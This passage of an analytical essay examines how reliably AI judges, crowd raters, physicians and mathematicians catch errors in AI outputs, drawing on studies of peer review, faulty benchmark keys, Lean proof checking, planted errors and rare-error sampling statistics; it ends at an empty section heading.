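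For 83% of the human criticisms, the three AI reviewers together criticised the same part of the paper, but they made the same objection for only 46%. An AI judge's flag may therefore be more useful for deciding where a specialist should look than for identifying what is wrong there.

Kim and colleagues also built an automatic test from 78 of the papers, and the newer models they tried were not clearly better than the older ones at recovering the points human reviewers had made. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 39.0% of the fully positive points, against 38.4% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 recovered 26.6%, less than GPT-5.2's 32.3%. The limit of five criticisms was part of the problem. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in their own reviewing tool with a limit of fifteen, it recovered 42.3%.

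The automatic test uses a model in place of the specialists to decide whether a criticism is correct. In a trial on 908 criticisms that two specialists had rated, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the specialists 87.9% of the time, and they agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. But a judge that approved every criticism would have done about as well as the model, because the agreement figures imply that the specialists called about 89% of the criticisms correct. The figures also imply that the specialists both rejected only 36 criticisms and disagreed on 129, so there were few clear errors on which to test the model.

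### What a second AI judge adds

As with crowd raters, adding more AI judges helps only if they notice different things. To measure this, Kim and colleagues compared each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. They counted two criticisms as a match if both raised the same objection to the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% from two humans and 5% from a human and an AI.

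The sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference, because two long reviews contain many unrelated pairs of criticisms even if they share several points. On average, a criticism by one AI reviewer has about 0.9 counterparts in another's list of roughly four, while a human criticism has about 0.3 counterparts in another human's list of roughly nine. By this measure, which adjusts for length, AI reviewers repeat each other three times as much as people do. The 3% overlap between human reviewers is also a rough figure, because GPT-5.4 did the matching and wrongly matched about 3% of unrelated pairs, which the researchers had to correct for.

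Three AI reviewers that each raise 36.3% of the important human criticisms should together raise 1 − 0.637³, or 74%, if they notice them independently. They actually raised 59.2%, about the same as the 1 − 0.637², or 59.4%, expected from two independent reviewers. Across all human criticisms, important or not, the three covered 46.3%, and two independent reviewers would have covered 46.6%. Some of the shortfall may come from criticisms that are hard for anyone to think of, which would also limit a human panel.

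AI judges from different companies have similar gaps in other work too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model in October 2026 on questions with reliable answers. Each model got about a third of the questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on roughly 12% of the questions, but both were wrong on 25%. When one model failed, the other failed too about 70% of the time. When either model was paired with a small group of people instead, the model and the group were both wrong on 21–22% of the questions.

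A developer who gets approvals from three AI judges has much less than three independent opinions. The models probably share blind spots because they train on much of the same public text. If specialists teach a convention in the laboratory and seldom write it down, all the models may lack it. According to Kim and colleagues' figures, replacing one human reviewer with an AI barely reduces a panel's variety, but replacing all of them reduces it more.

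### Reviews that win a comparison

King and Worthington (October 2026) reached a much stronger conclusion in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They took 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to review papers before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who responded to a survey, 88% rated their human reviews as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, once with the experts' instructions and once with web access and a prompt written for the model.

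OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI reviews won by wide margins in every area, from methods to use of sources. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 based its overall ranking on the two reviews alone, but when the researchers later gave it the manuscripts as well, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. Three former journal editors made 30 blind comparisons and chose Claude's review in 26 of them, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report.

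In *Is AI review better than human review?*, a blog post from 31 October, computational biologist Heng Li (2026) objects to both the AI models and the editors as judges of reviews. Li argues that AI models think alike, so a model is the wrong judge of another model's review. Li also argues that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, and could not assess a review's scientific depth.

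To test whether a model might favour AI prose, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. This controls for style, but a more serious bias could remain. If GPT-5.5 and Claude tend to identify the same problems, GPT-5.5 will rate Claude's criticisms highly however they are worded, and will undervalue a human point that neither model would have raised. The overlap between AI reviewers in the *Nature* papers makes this plausible, though Kim and colleagues tested older models.

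The two studies also differ on accuracy. The specialists in Kim and colleagues' study found incorrect criticisms more often in the AI reviews than in the best human ones, while King and Worthington found them far less often. This may be partly because Claude Opus 4.8 is newer and the papers came from different fields. The method of checking may also matter. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscript, which exposes a misreading but not a mistaken idea of what a field requires. GPT-5.2's complaint about the CERN paper described the manuscript accurately, and only a particle physicist would have known to dismiss it.

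Li thinks authors and reviewers are better judges and finds that they generally don't prefer AI reviews, but the evidence Li cites is mixed. In one 2026 study, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors at AAAI-26, a conference that gave an AI review to each of about 23,000 papers, preferred the AI reviews in more categories, though they complained of nitpicking, wordiness and weak judgment of the big picture. Li concedes that authors might favour whichever review gives them less to do.

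Li also objects that the planted-error study has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences. This matters less to a developer, who only wants a judge to find errors.

None of these preference tests measures what a review left out. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) argues that AI reviews can do the job of improving papers, but that deciding what to publish still takes an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust. A useful suggestion helps an author even if the reviewer overlooked three other problems. But a developer who releases every output that an AI judge passed is relying on the judge not to have missed errors. A judge can win every comparison of written criticisms and still miss so many errors that its approval is weak evidence that an output is correct.

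### People working with AI help

The other way to get more from human expertise is to have people and models work on the same question. Shi and colleagues tested this with 416 raters, who gave 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. The raters were not specialists but crowd workers, recruited on Prolific from a pool of people who do AI-related tasks. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the group's answer.

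Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of the questions and the Sonnet model on 65.3%, but they did not always miss the same ones. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would be right on 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues then gave raters two forms of help. Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, without marking which it preferred. Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The groups' accuracy fell to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and rose to 64.5% with Gemini's. The table shows what produced these small changes, in approximate counts per 1,000 questions calculated from the published percentages.

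| | Model wrong | Of these, people right without help | With help | Model right | Of these, people right without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 347 | 127 | 71 | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Gemini, smaller questions | 366 | 132 | 80 | 634 | 493 | 566 |

On questions that the model got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. Their accuracy rose mainly on questions that the model got right. Raters working with Gemini were therefore more accurate on average, but they corrected about 40% fewer of its errors.

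Showing alternatives did little to prevent this. On a set of questions about lying models, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though the display did not reveal Sonnet's top candidate. Gemini was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but it answered 96% of the smaller questions on one set about cultural knowledge, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. On detailed plans that were unsafe, the groups' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

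Shi and colleagues defined the model's errors by the answers it gave on its own, but for two of the eight sets of questions it could search the web when working alone and not when assisting. Some of the lost corrections may therefore reflect worse advice as well as deference to the model.

The researchers also tried combining the human's and the model's answers afterward, using rules that chose between them according to their confidence. Across 260 combinations of data and method, even the best rule for each did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than using whichever source was better alone. People and models make different mistakes, but the researchers found no reliable way to tell which of the two was wrong. A developer who wants a reviewer to catch the model's errors would do well to record the reviewer's verdict before showing the model's. Specialists might defer less to the model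 in their own subfield, but the data from these raters can't show whether they do.

### When the specialists' answers are wrong

Developers score an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with specialists' answers. This becomes unreliable once the model is as good at the subject as the specialists are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026) examined 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very hard for AI. It audited 98 questions on which the original grading had rejected the model's answers, and attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the test, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Without the faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. In a second test, on the theory of solids and liquids, reviewers found errors in 30 of 50 questions.

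Such mistakes are harder to notice when no specialist reads the model's reasoning. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test from October, uses unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and automatically grades only the final answers. If a reference answer in a test like this is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point.

Seeded errors and answer keys can make a strong AI judge look worse than it is, because a correct objection to the key counts as a false alarm. When a judge and a specialist disagree, it makes sense to ask a second specialist before blaming either. Grading only final answers can miss errors, since a model can reach the right number by a faulty argument.

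### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer can check the argument itself. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. Fluent writing cannot make it accept a step that doesn't follow. One answer to First Proof's problem 8 failed because it claimed that certain neighbourhoods need not overlap. That claim could not have passed in Lean, because the kernel accepts a claim only with a proof.

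But the kernel can't verify that the formal statement matches the theorem its author intended. People still have to check that, as three kinds of mismatch show.

Lean's conventions may differ from ordinary ones. For example, its mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 so that division always gives an answer. Lean therefore accepts a proof, using *x* = 0, that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, even though this statement is false in ordinary mathematics.

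A definition may also contain a mistake, so that no object can satisfy it. Any theorem about all such objects is then automatically true and therefore uninformative.

Finally, the formal statement may be an easier version of the intended one. Some of ChatGPT's attempts at First Proof's problem 2 made the problem easier by choosing a new function for each member of the family instead of one function for all of them. In Lean, the difference could be as small as writing "for every member there is a function" instead of "there is a function such that for every member". Lean would certify a correct proof of either statement. An attentive outsider might notice the order of the phrases, but only a specialist can tell whether the pages of underlying definitions describe the right family.

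This kind of checking covers only part of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026. Natalya Samoilova, writing for N + 1, reports that they form 372 groups of results in seventeen branches of mathematics. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Readers, including specialists in many small subfields, have to check the arguments in the remaining 400 or so. Even when a manuscript has proof code, someone has to compare the formal statement with the published one.

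Checking that a formal statement matches the informal claim can be easy. One of the results proves that nobody can colour the plane with five colours so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours. The smallest number of colours that works is therefore six or seven. Lean has checked the proof, and a reader who knows some Lean but has no expertise in geometry could confirm that the formal statement matches the claim about five colours. For a result in representation theory, a specialist may need to spend an hour on the definitions, but that is still far less work than following the whole proof.

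Whether the proof checker Lean would catch a sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts depends on where the error is. If the wrong sign makes a step in the proof invalid, Lean will reject the proof. If it is in a definition or in the theorem itself, Lean will check a proof about the wrong object. A correct formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written version, which most mathematicians will read, is free of mistakes.

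Most fields have no equivalent of the Lean proof checker. Advice on what a person with pancreatic cancer should eat can't be formalized in Lean, so a developer who wants to check it still needs someone who treats the disease.

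## How reliable specialists are, and how to measure it

A doctor who treats pancreatic cancer can still overlook a mistake in advice about it, and two such doctors may disagree over whether a sentence is a mistake. Specialist review therefore has a catch rate and a false alarm rate, as crowd and AI review do. The specialist's rates are harder to measure because researchers usually treat the specialist's verdict as the correct answer when they score other reviewers. To check the specialist, an auditor needs a separate reference, such as a second specialist's verdict or a deliberately planted error.

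### How First Proof graded its second batch

In the second round of First Proof, the organisers themselves tested four AI systems on ten new problems from unpublished research and recruited specialists to grade the results. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams had built on public models. One system produced nothing for one problem, which left 39 solutions.

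*First Proof Second Batch* describes how solutions to its problems were graded. The people who wrote each problem suggested mathematicians who knew the area well enough to judge a solution. After several rounds of invitations, 30 agreed to referee, three for each problem. The organisers gave each solution a random animal name to hide which system had written it. Each solution then went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026 and gave most weight to correctness. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own verdicts. The editors read their reports and settled on one grade per solution.

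| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the strategy | 19 |

Some referees asked where one grade ended and the next began. For solutions with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge fixing the problem. If the referee was so confident in the fix that nobody would need to check it, the solution needed minor revisions. Otherwise it needed major ones. This test is useful outside mathematics too, because it replaces a vague question about how bad an error is with a practical one about whether the correction will need more specialist time. The editors added that a correct and comprehensible solution should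 never be graded below minor revisions, however badly it was written or cited.

The referees still disagreed in places. One thought a solution to problem 1 needed minor revisions, while another called it essentially flawless apart from a misleading summary of the strategy halfway through. The editors chose minor revisions. A solution to problem 8 relied on a claim it described as known. One of the papers it cited proves only a special case, and another is irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on this gap and came to think the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether that called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

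A solution to problem 10 had a similar gap. It cited a paper for its main technical result without showing how the paper applied. One referee placed the solution between major revisions and rejection, another chose major revisions because the rest of the strategy was coherent, and the editors settled on major revisions. The two solutions got different grades for much the same fault, and the editors' test did not cover the line between major revisions and rejection.

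None of these disagreements changed whether a solution passed, since the organisers counted the top two grades as passes and the bottom two as failures. In the first round, mathematicians who disagreed about a solution also agreed on its mathematical content. A developer who needs only a pass or a fail can therefore expect more agreement from specialists than one who asks for finer grades.

But agreement among the referees doesn't show that they caught every error. Many of the failed solutions had large faults. One answer to problem 4 cited an earlier paper for a theorem equivalent to the problem itself. The paper contains no such statement, and all three referees noticed. An answer to problem 5, which asks whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium, had a subtler error. It needed a property to hold everywhere, but the theorem it cited guarantees this only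 *almost* everywhere, which allows exceptions. The editors remark that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. All three referees recommended rejection, but the editors credit only one with the explanation, so it is unclear whether the other two found the same error.

The referees were also not fully independent of each other or of the problems. They worked in the same place and could talk. One referee of problem 2 complained that a solution cited other papers but "it is pretty shocking that mine is not", which suggests that the referee was Richard Schwartz, who set the problem and whose paper the solution had not cited. An author is the best person to recognise their own uncredited ideas, but may be slower to notice a fault in an approach they share.

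### Physicians judging the same answers

To estimate how often individual specialists are wrong, researchers can have many of them judge the same outputs. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians each judge AI answers to the same 200 medical questions. Five models answered each question, giving about a thousand answers. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers that both were willing to judge (a kappa of 0.612).

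If each answer is either right or wrong, one of the two physicians is mistaken whenever they disagree. They disagreed on 15.9% of answers, so their average error rate must have been at least half that, or about 8%. The true rate may be higher, because two physicians can make the same mistake. They also saw a reference answer, which probably made them agree more often.

Physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, where the upper quartile was 41%. Judging by their affiliations, eight of the ten worked in neurology departments, while the questions came from study material for Germany's general medical examination. On a question about kidneys, for example, many of these physicians were therefore close to generalist reviewers.

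Abstentions are useful because they show a developer which outputs need a different specialist. AI judges rarely abstain. Of the nine that Philipp and colleagues tested, seven abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and two of the strongest never did. Even so, the best of the nine agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as a single physician did. Asking physicians to predict which questions will be hard is less useful than recording abstentions, because they agreed poorly on difficulty (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208).

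Another way to get the right specialist is to match questions to reviewers in advance. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected four public chatbots' answers to 222 questions that patients commonly ask. They assigned the questions to fifteen physicians by specialty and interest, and hid which chatbot had written each answer. The physicians judged 31% of the 888 answers problematic, ranging from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The share judged unsafe ranged from 5% to about 13% across the chatbots. The chatbots date from late 2024, so these rates describe old models.

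The physicians' comments show what such matching can catch. Gemini wrote that a mother with herpes could express milk from the affected breast and feed it to her baby. This could infect the baby with herpes, which is often fatal in infants. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice for a constipated baby, without mentioning that infants under six months should not have water. Both suggestions sound caring and sensible, and a reviewer who treats only adults might not flag them.

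Only one physician judged the answers to each question, so the study can't show how many problems that physician missed or how many colleagues would have objected to the same answers. For example, one physician marked down Llama's advice to eat 500 to 750 fewer calories a day because it could be unsafe for some people, but others might have accepted it. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable because the same physician judged all four answers to a question, and a strict physician would be strict with all of them. Draelos and colleagues chose to cover more questions rather than have several physicians judge fewer, and for this reason they made no statistical comparison between topics.

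Specialists can differ widely in strictness. In a test reported in *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), three physicians judged the same 100 AI answers about hospital patients' records without knowing which of two systems had produced them. Two had more than twenty years of experience, and one of these was Stinard, who had built one of the systems. They accepted 46 and 39 of the answers as correct. The third, a resident still in training, accepted 65. The estimated error rate therefore ranged from 35% to 61%, depending on the physician. The resident also found almost no difference between the two systems, while each senior physician found a gap of at least 30 percentage points. Stinard notes that with so few answers, the resident's ratings can't rule out a real gap of up to about 22 points.

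A cheap compromise is to have two specialists judge a random subset and one specialist judge the rest. Philipp and colleagues did something similar. They gave 200 shared questions to all ten physicians and each of the other 3,600 to only two, and the tenth physician helped settle disagreements. The shared subset shows how strict each reviewer is, so an auditor can tell whether one subfield looks safer than another only because its reviewer was lenient.

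### When the answer key is at fault

The main finding of the physicians' review in *ClinicalBench* was that more than half of the reference answers checked were defective. The benchmark has 400 questions, such as whether a patient still has a certain condition. Software had generated most of the reference answers from doctors' notes, and physicians had corrected 54. Stinard audited 120 of the questions and found that 56% of their reference answers were defective. The two outside physicians, who reviewed a smaller set, put the share at 61–64%.

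A frequent cause of errors in the answer key was the phrase "history of", as in "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure). The software treated the condition as over, but doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition that the patient still has. This is a specialist-only error, since an engineer checking the key would have had little reason to object when "history of" suggests the past in everyday English.

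Many of the AI models' apparent mistakes were therefore mistakes in the reference answers or the grading. The models were correct 59% of the time when the reference answer was wrong and only 46% of the time when it was right. An automatic grader that looked for keywords added more errors. It was stricter than the physicians in 40% of cases and more lenient in 5%.

Because software wrote most of these answers, the 56% does not measure how often specialists err. It does show that an unchecked key can penalise reviewers for being right, as the faulty physics keys penalised AI models. The auditor should have a specialist recheck the items on which reviewers and the key disagree, and also a random sample of those on which they agree, since the reviewers may share some of the key's errors.

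Before the test, First Proof's organisers sent each problem's human solution to an outside referee, and the authors revised some solutions in response.

### What scientists overlooked in answers about their own papers

Specialists can overlook errors even in the subject they know best. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built an AI system to answer questions about scientific papers. Two scientists on the team asked it about papers they had written. They and a model developer then described what was wrong with the 68 answers, and the team sorted the descriptions into 20 error patterns.

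The scientists and the developer noticed some different things. Together they used 49 labels for errors and other features of the answers. Both used 20 of these, only the scientists used 15, and only the developer used 14. One answer about tests of a microphone array left out the main early test. The developer marked it as lacking detail, but the scientist also saw that it got the order of events wrong.

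The researchers then turned the patterns into a checklist of 34 questions and tried it with ten other scientists at NASA. Each scientist chose three of their own papers, wrote twelve questions about them and read the system's answers. In a two-hour session, they first pointed out whatever seemed wrong, then went through the answers again with the checklist.

Without the checklist, the scientists were good at judging content. All ten noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper. One had asked what a diffractive optic is, and the answer listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but not diffraction, the principle that gives the device its name. However, only one scientist reported a made-up citation in the first part, and that was partly luck, since the scientist noticed a mistake in their own name. Eight reported one in the second part, though the paper's text names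 only five of them.

The checklist probably helped, but the study can't show how much, because the scientists always used it on their second reading and no comparison group read the answers twice without it. The system also ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now old model, so its errors may have been more obvious than a current model's.

Anyone with a library catalogue can find out that a paper doesn't exist. The scientists could have done so too, but they were concentrating on the science, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest they may not have known that models invent references. A specialist's clean review is therefore strong evidence only about what the specialist checked. Software can do part of the citation checking, which would leave specialists more time for errors nobody else can find. That matters because the scientists found the 34-question checklist tiring.

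Evidence from scientific journals suggests that a checklist helps only if reviewers work through it. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at two studies covering 421 manuscripts and concluded that emailing reviewers a reminder to use a checklist probably has little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods and results. But Chauvin (2019) reports that early-career researchers who had trained with a checklist-based tool were more likely than a journal's usual reviewers to detect inadequate reporting in clinical trials.

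### Planting errors

For decades, medical journals have tested reviewers by adding errors to papers. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to established reviewers, none of whom found more than five. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, a catch rate of about 25%. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports made a difference. Greater accountability alone therefore seems unlikely to raise the catch rate.

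Similar experiments gave similar results. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites one in which 68% of reviewers did not notice that a fictitious paper's results did not support its conclusions, and another in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine major errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest of these experiments, which later served as the human baseline for AI judges. Reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of training or to none. Cochrane's review of such trials concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

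These catch rates may understate how many errors specialists would catch for a developer. A journal reviewer may find one fatal flaw, recommend rejection and stop looking, or may notice a small mistake and not mention it. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking specialists to list every error they find. The experiments also tested mostly general faults of method, so they don't show how often a paediatric oncologist would miss a mistake about childhood cancer.

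To test specialists in a narrow field, an auditor needs errors from that field. The auditor can use mistakes that specialists have already confirmed in the model's earlier outputs, such as the confusion of "everywhere" with "almost everywhere" in First Proof, or ask a specialist outside the review panel to write new ones. Someone else in the field should confirm that each planted error is an error, since the auditor could otherwise repeat the problem with the *ClinicalBench* key. The auditor then mixes the altered outputs with ordinary ones and doesn't tell the reviewers how many were altered. A flag counts as a catch only if it identifies the planted mistake, because a reviewer may object to a different sentence.

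Suppose the auditor plants 40 errors and the specialists catch 24, a catch rate of 60%. If they also find 30 real errors, the estimated total of real errors is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50, so they missed about 20. But with only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 74%, and the total of real errors anywhere from 41 to 67.

The catch rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose 20 of the 40 were slips any doctor could see and 20 concerned the subfield, and the specialists caught 18 of the first group and 6 of the second. If most of the model's real mistakes concern the subfield, the relevant catch rate is closer to 30% than to 60%, and the 30 real errors found would suggest a total of about 100. The auditor should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error, though planted errors can't cover kinds that nobody has thought of.

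### Comparing two reviewers' lists

An auditor can also estimate how many errors reviewers missed without planting any, by having two specialists review the same outputs separately and comparing their lists. The formula is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors that each reviewer found, *m* is the number that both found, and *N* is the estimated total. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch already carry a mark.

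Suppose Anna finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, with 4 on both lists. Ben caught 4 of Anna's 12, so he seems to catch a third of the errors. If the 10 he found are a third of the total, there are 30 in all. Together they found 18 (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 remain.

Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. One more error on both lists would have made the estimate 24, and one fewer would have made it 40. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero. A standard correction for small numbers, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1, gives about 28 here. It makes the estimate less erratic but doesn't add the missing information.

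False alarms also distort the result. If two items that only Anna listed and two that only Ben listed weren't errors, the correct calculation would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. Somebody has to check the disputed items before the auditor applies the formula.

The calculation assumes that Ben is as likely to catch an error Anna missed as one she found. This is rarely true, because some errors are easier to see than others. Imagine a set of outputs with 60 errors. Twenty are easy, and each reviewer catches 80% of them. Forty are hard, and each reviewer catches 5%. On average, each finds 16 easy errors and 2 hard ones, 18 in all. Both find about 13 of the same errors, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 25 (18 × 18 ÷ 12.9). The two have found about 23 different errors between them, so they seem to have missed only 2, but they have missed about 37.

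In general, the formula multiplies the true total by

(average of *p*₁) × (average of *p*₂) ÷ (average of *p*₁*p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two reviewers' chances of catching a given error and the averages run over all the errors. If both reviewers tend to do well on the same errors, the denominator is larger than the numerator and the estimate is too low. It is too high if they have different strengths. When a statistician and a chemist review the same paper, their lists may hardly overlap even if each finds nearly everything in their own area. For this reason, both reviewers should come from the same field and look for the same things.

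An error that neither reviewer could have recognised doesn't affect the estimate, because it isn't counted in *n*₁, *n*₂ or *m*. If two cardiologists review answers that also contain mistakes about childhood cancer, the estimate will be the same whether there are five such mistakes or five hundred. The formula can estimate only how many errors the cardiologists could have recognised but missed. To learn about the childhood cancer mistakes, the developer has to bring in a paediatric oncologist or plant errors from that field.

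The reviewers must also work independently. First Proof published its referees' reports, so anyone could count how many errors two referees both found. But the referees had been free to discuss the mathematics, and a remark by one could have alerted another to a weak step. That would increase the overlap and make the estimate of missed errors too low.

### When errors are rare

Specialists may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as people do with targets in visual search. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed about 7% of them when half the pictures contained a tool, but about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find a target tend to give up on each picture sooner, and they also seem to want stronger evidence before they report one.

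The demand for stronger evidence could easily carry over from visual search to reading. A doctor who has just read fifty sound answers may give the next one the benefit of the doubt when a dose looks unusual. A reviewer skimming familiar advice is more likely to give up early than a referee who has to follow a proof line by line. Unlike someone doing a visual search, a reviewer often doesn't know what to look for. In that case the main obstacle is missing knowledge, which putting more errors in each batch would not supply.

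There is little direct evidence for text, apart from the hint from a few programmers in the silent-defect study. The studies of specialists provide little evidence about rare errors, because the errors in them were common. More than half of the First Proof solutions failed, physicians objected to 31% of the chatbot answers, and even the best of the five models in the German study was wrong on about a third of the questions. Specialists who did well when errors were this common might do worse with a model that makes one mistake in a hundred answers.

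This also affects tests with planted errors. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 10 real errors and the auditor adds 100 altered outputs. The share of outputs with errors rises from 1% to about 10%. If specialists catch 60% of errors in the test but only 40% in ordinary work, they will find 4 of the next 10 real errors. Dividing 4 by the test's 60% catch rate gives an estimate of about 7 real errors, so the auditor will think the specialists missed about 3 when they missed 6.

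An auditor can avoid the mismatch by keeping some planted errors in every batch, as airport security does when it adds fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. The auditor then measures the catch rate under the same conditions as the real review, and reviewers who expect to find something may stay more alert. But specialists also spend part of their scarce time on errors the auditor already knows about.

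## How many checks a rare error requires

Suppose that one output in a thousand contains an error. An auditor draws outputs at random from the sampling frame and gives them to a reviewer who catches every error and never raises a false alarm. Each output has a 99.9% chance of being correct, so the reviewer has a 90% chance of finding nothing in 100 checks and a 37% chance of finding nothing in 1,000.

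If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs enough checks to bring the chance of finding none, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, down to 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once, an error in one output per hundred requires 299 checks, and an error in one per thousand requires 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight widely used sets of AI safety tests with these figures. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 12% chance of passing all of them.

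Measuring the error rate takes far more checks than finding one error. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* explains how YouTube estimates the share of its videos that break its rules. To get within 20% of the true share, reviewers need to find roughly 100 offending videos. If one video in a thousand broke a rule, they would have to watch about 100,000 randomly chosen videos.

### What a clean sample rules out

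An auditor usually doesn't know the error rate and has only a clean sample, but can use the same equation to find the highest plausible error rate. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 1 minus the *n*th root of 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *np* ≈ 3 and the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another. The rule is a close approximation even for small samples. After 20 operations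 without a complication, it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with an exact limit of 14%.

If specialists had checked a random 100 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and found nothing wrong, up to 3% of the manuscripts, or about 20, could still have contained errors. Reporting a zero error rate would hide that possibility. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how many records in a large collection match a description. When its sample contains no matches, the tool can show "fewer than" some number instead of zero.

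The rule of three doesn't apply once the reviewer has found an error. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, works for any count. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses it to limit the error rate of AI judges. The paper defines the upper limit as the highest error rate that would still leave at least a chosen small chance, such as 5%, of finding no more errors than the reviewer found. With a 5% chance and 1,000 checks, the limit is 0.30% for no errors, 0.47% for one and 0.63% for two.

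The chance that the true rate is below the limit depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Kaur compares a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 with a safer one that fails on one in 2,000. The first has a 59% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure, and the second 77%. An auditor who thought beforehand that the model being tested was equally likely to be either one should still see a 44% chance that it is the worse one after a clean test. It would take 4,602 clean checks to shift the odds tenfold towards the safer model. If the failure rates were one in 100 and one in 200, 458 would be enough.

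The limit also applies only to the sampling frame. If the frame contains no questions about childhood cancer, a clean sample of any size provides no evidence about the model's answers to them. Kaur compared two public safety tests with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The tests may resemble deliberate attacks more closely, as their designers intended, but a clean result on them can't by itself set an upper limit on the error rate in ordinary use.

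### When the reviewer misses errors

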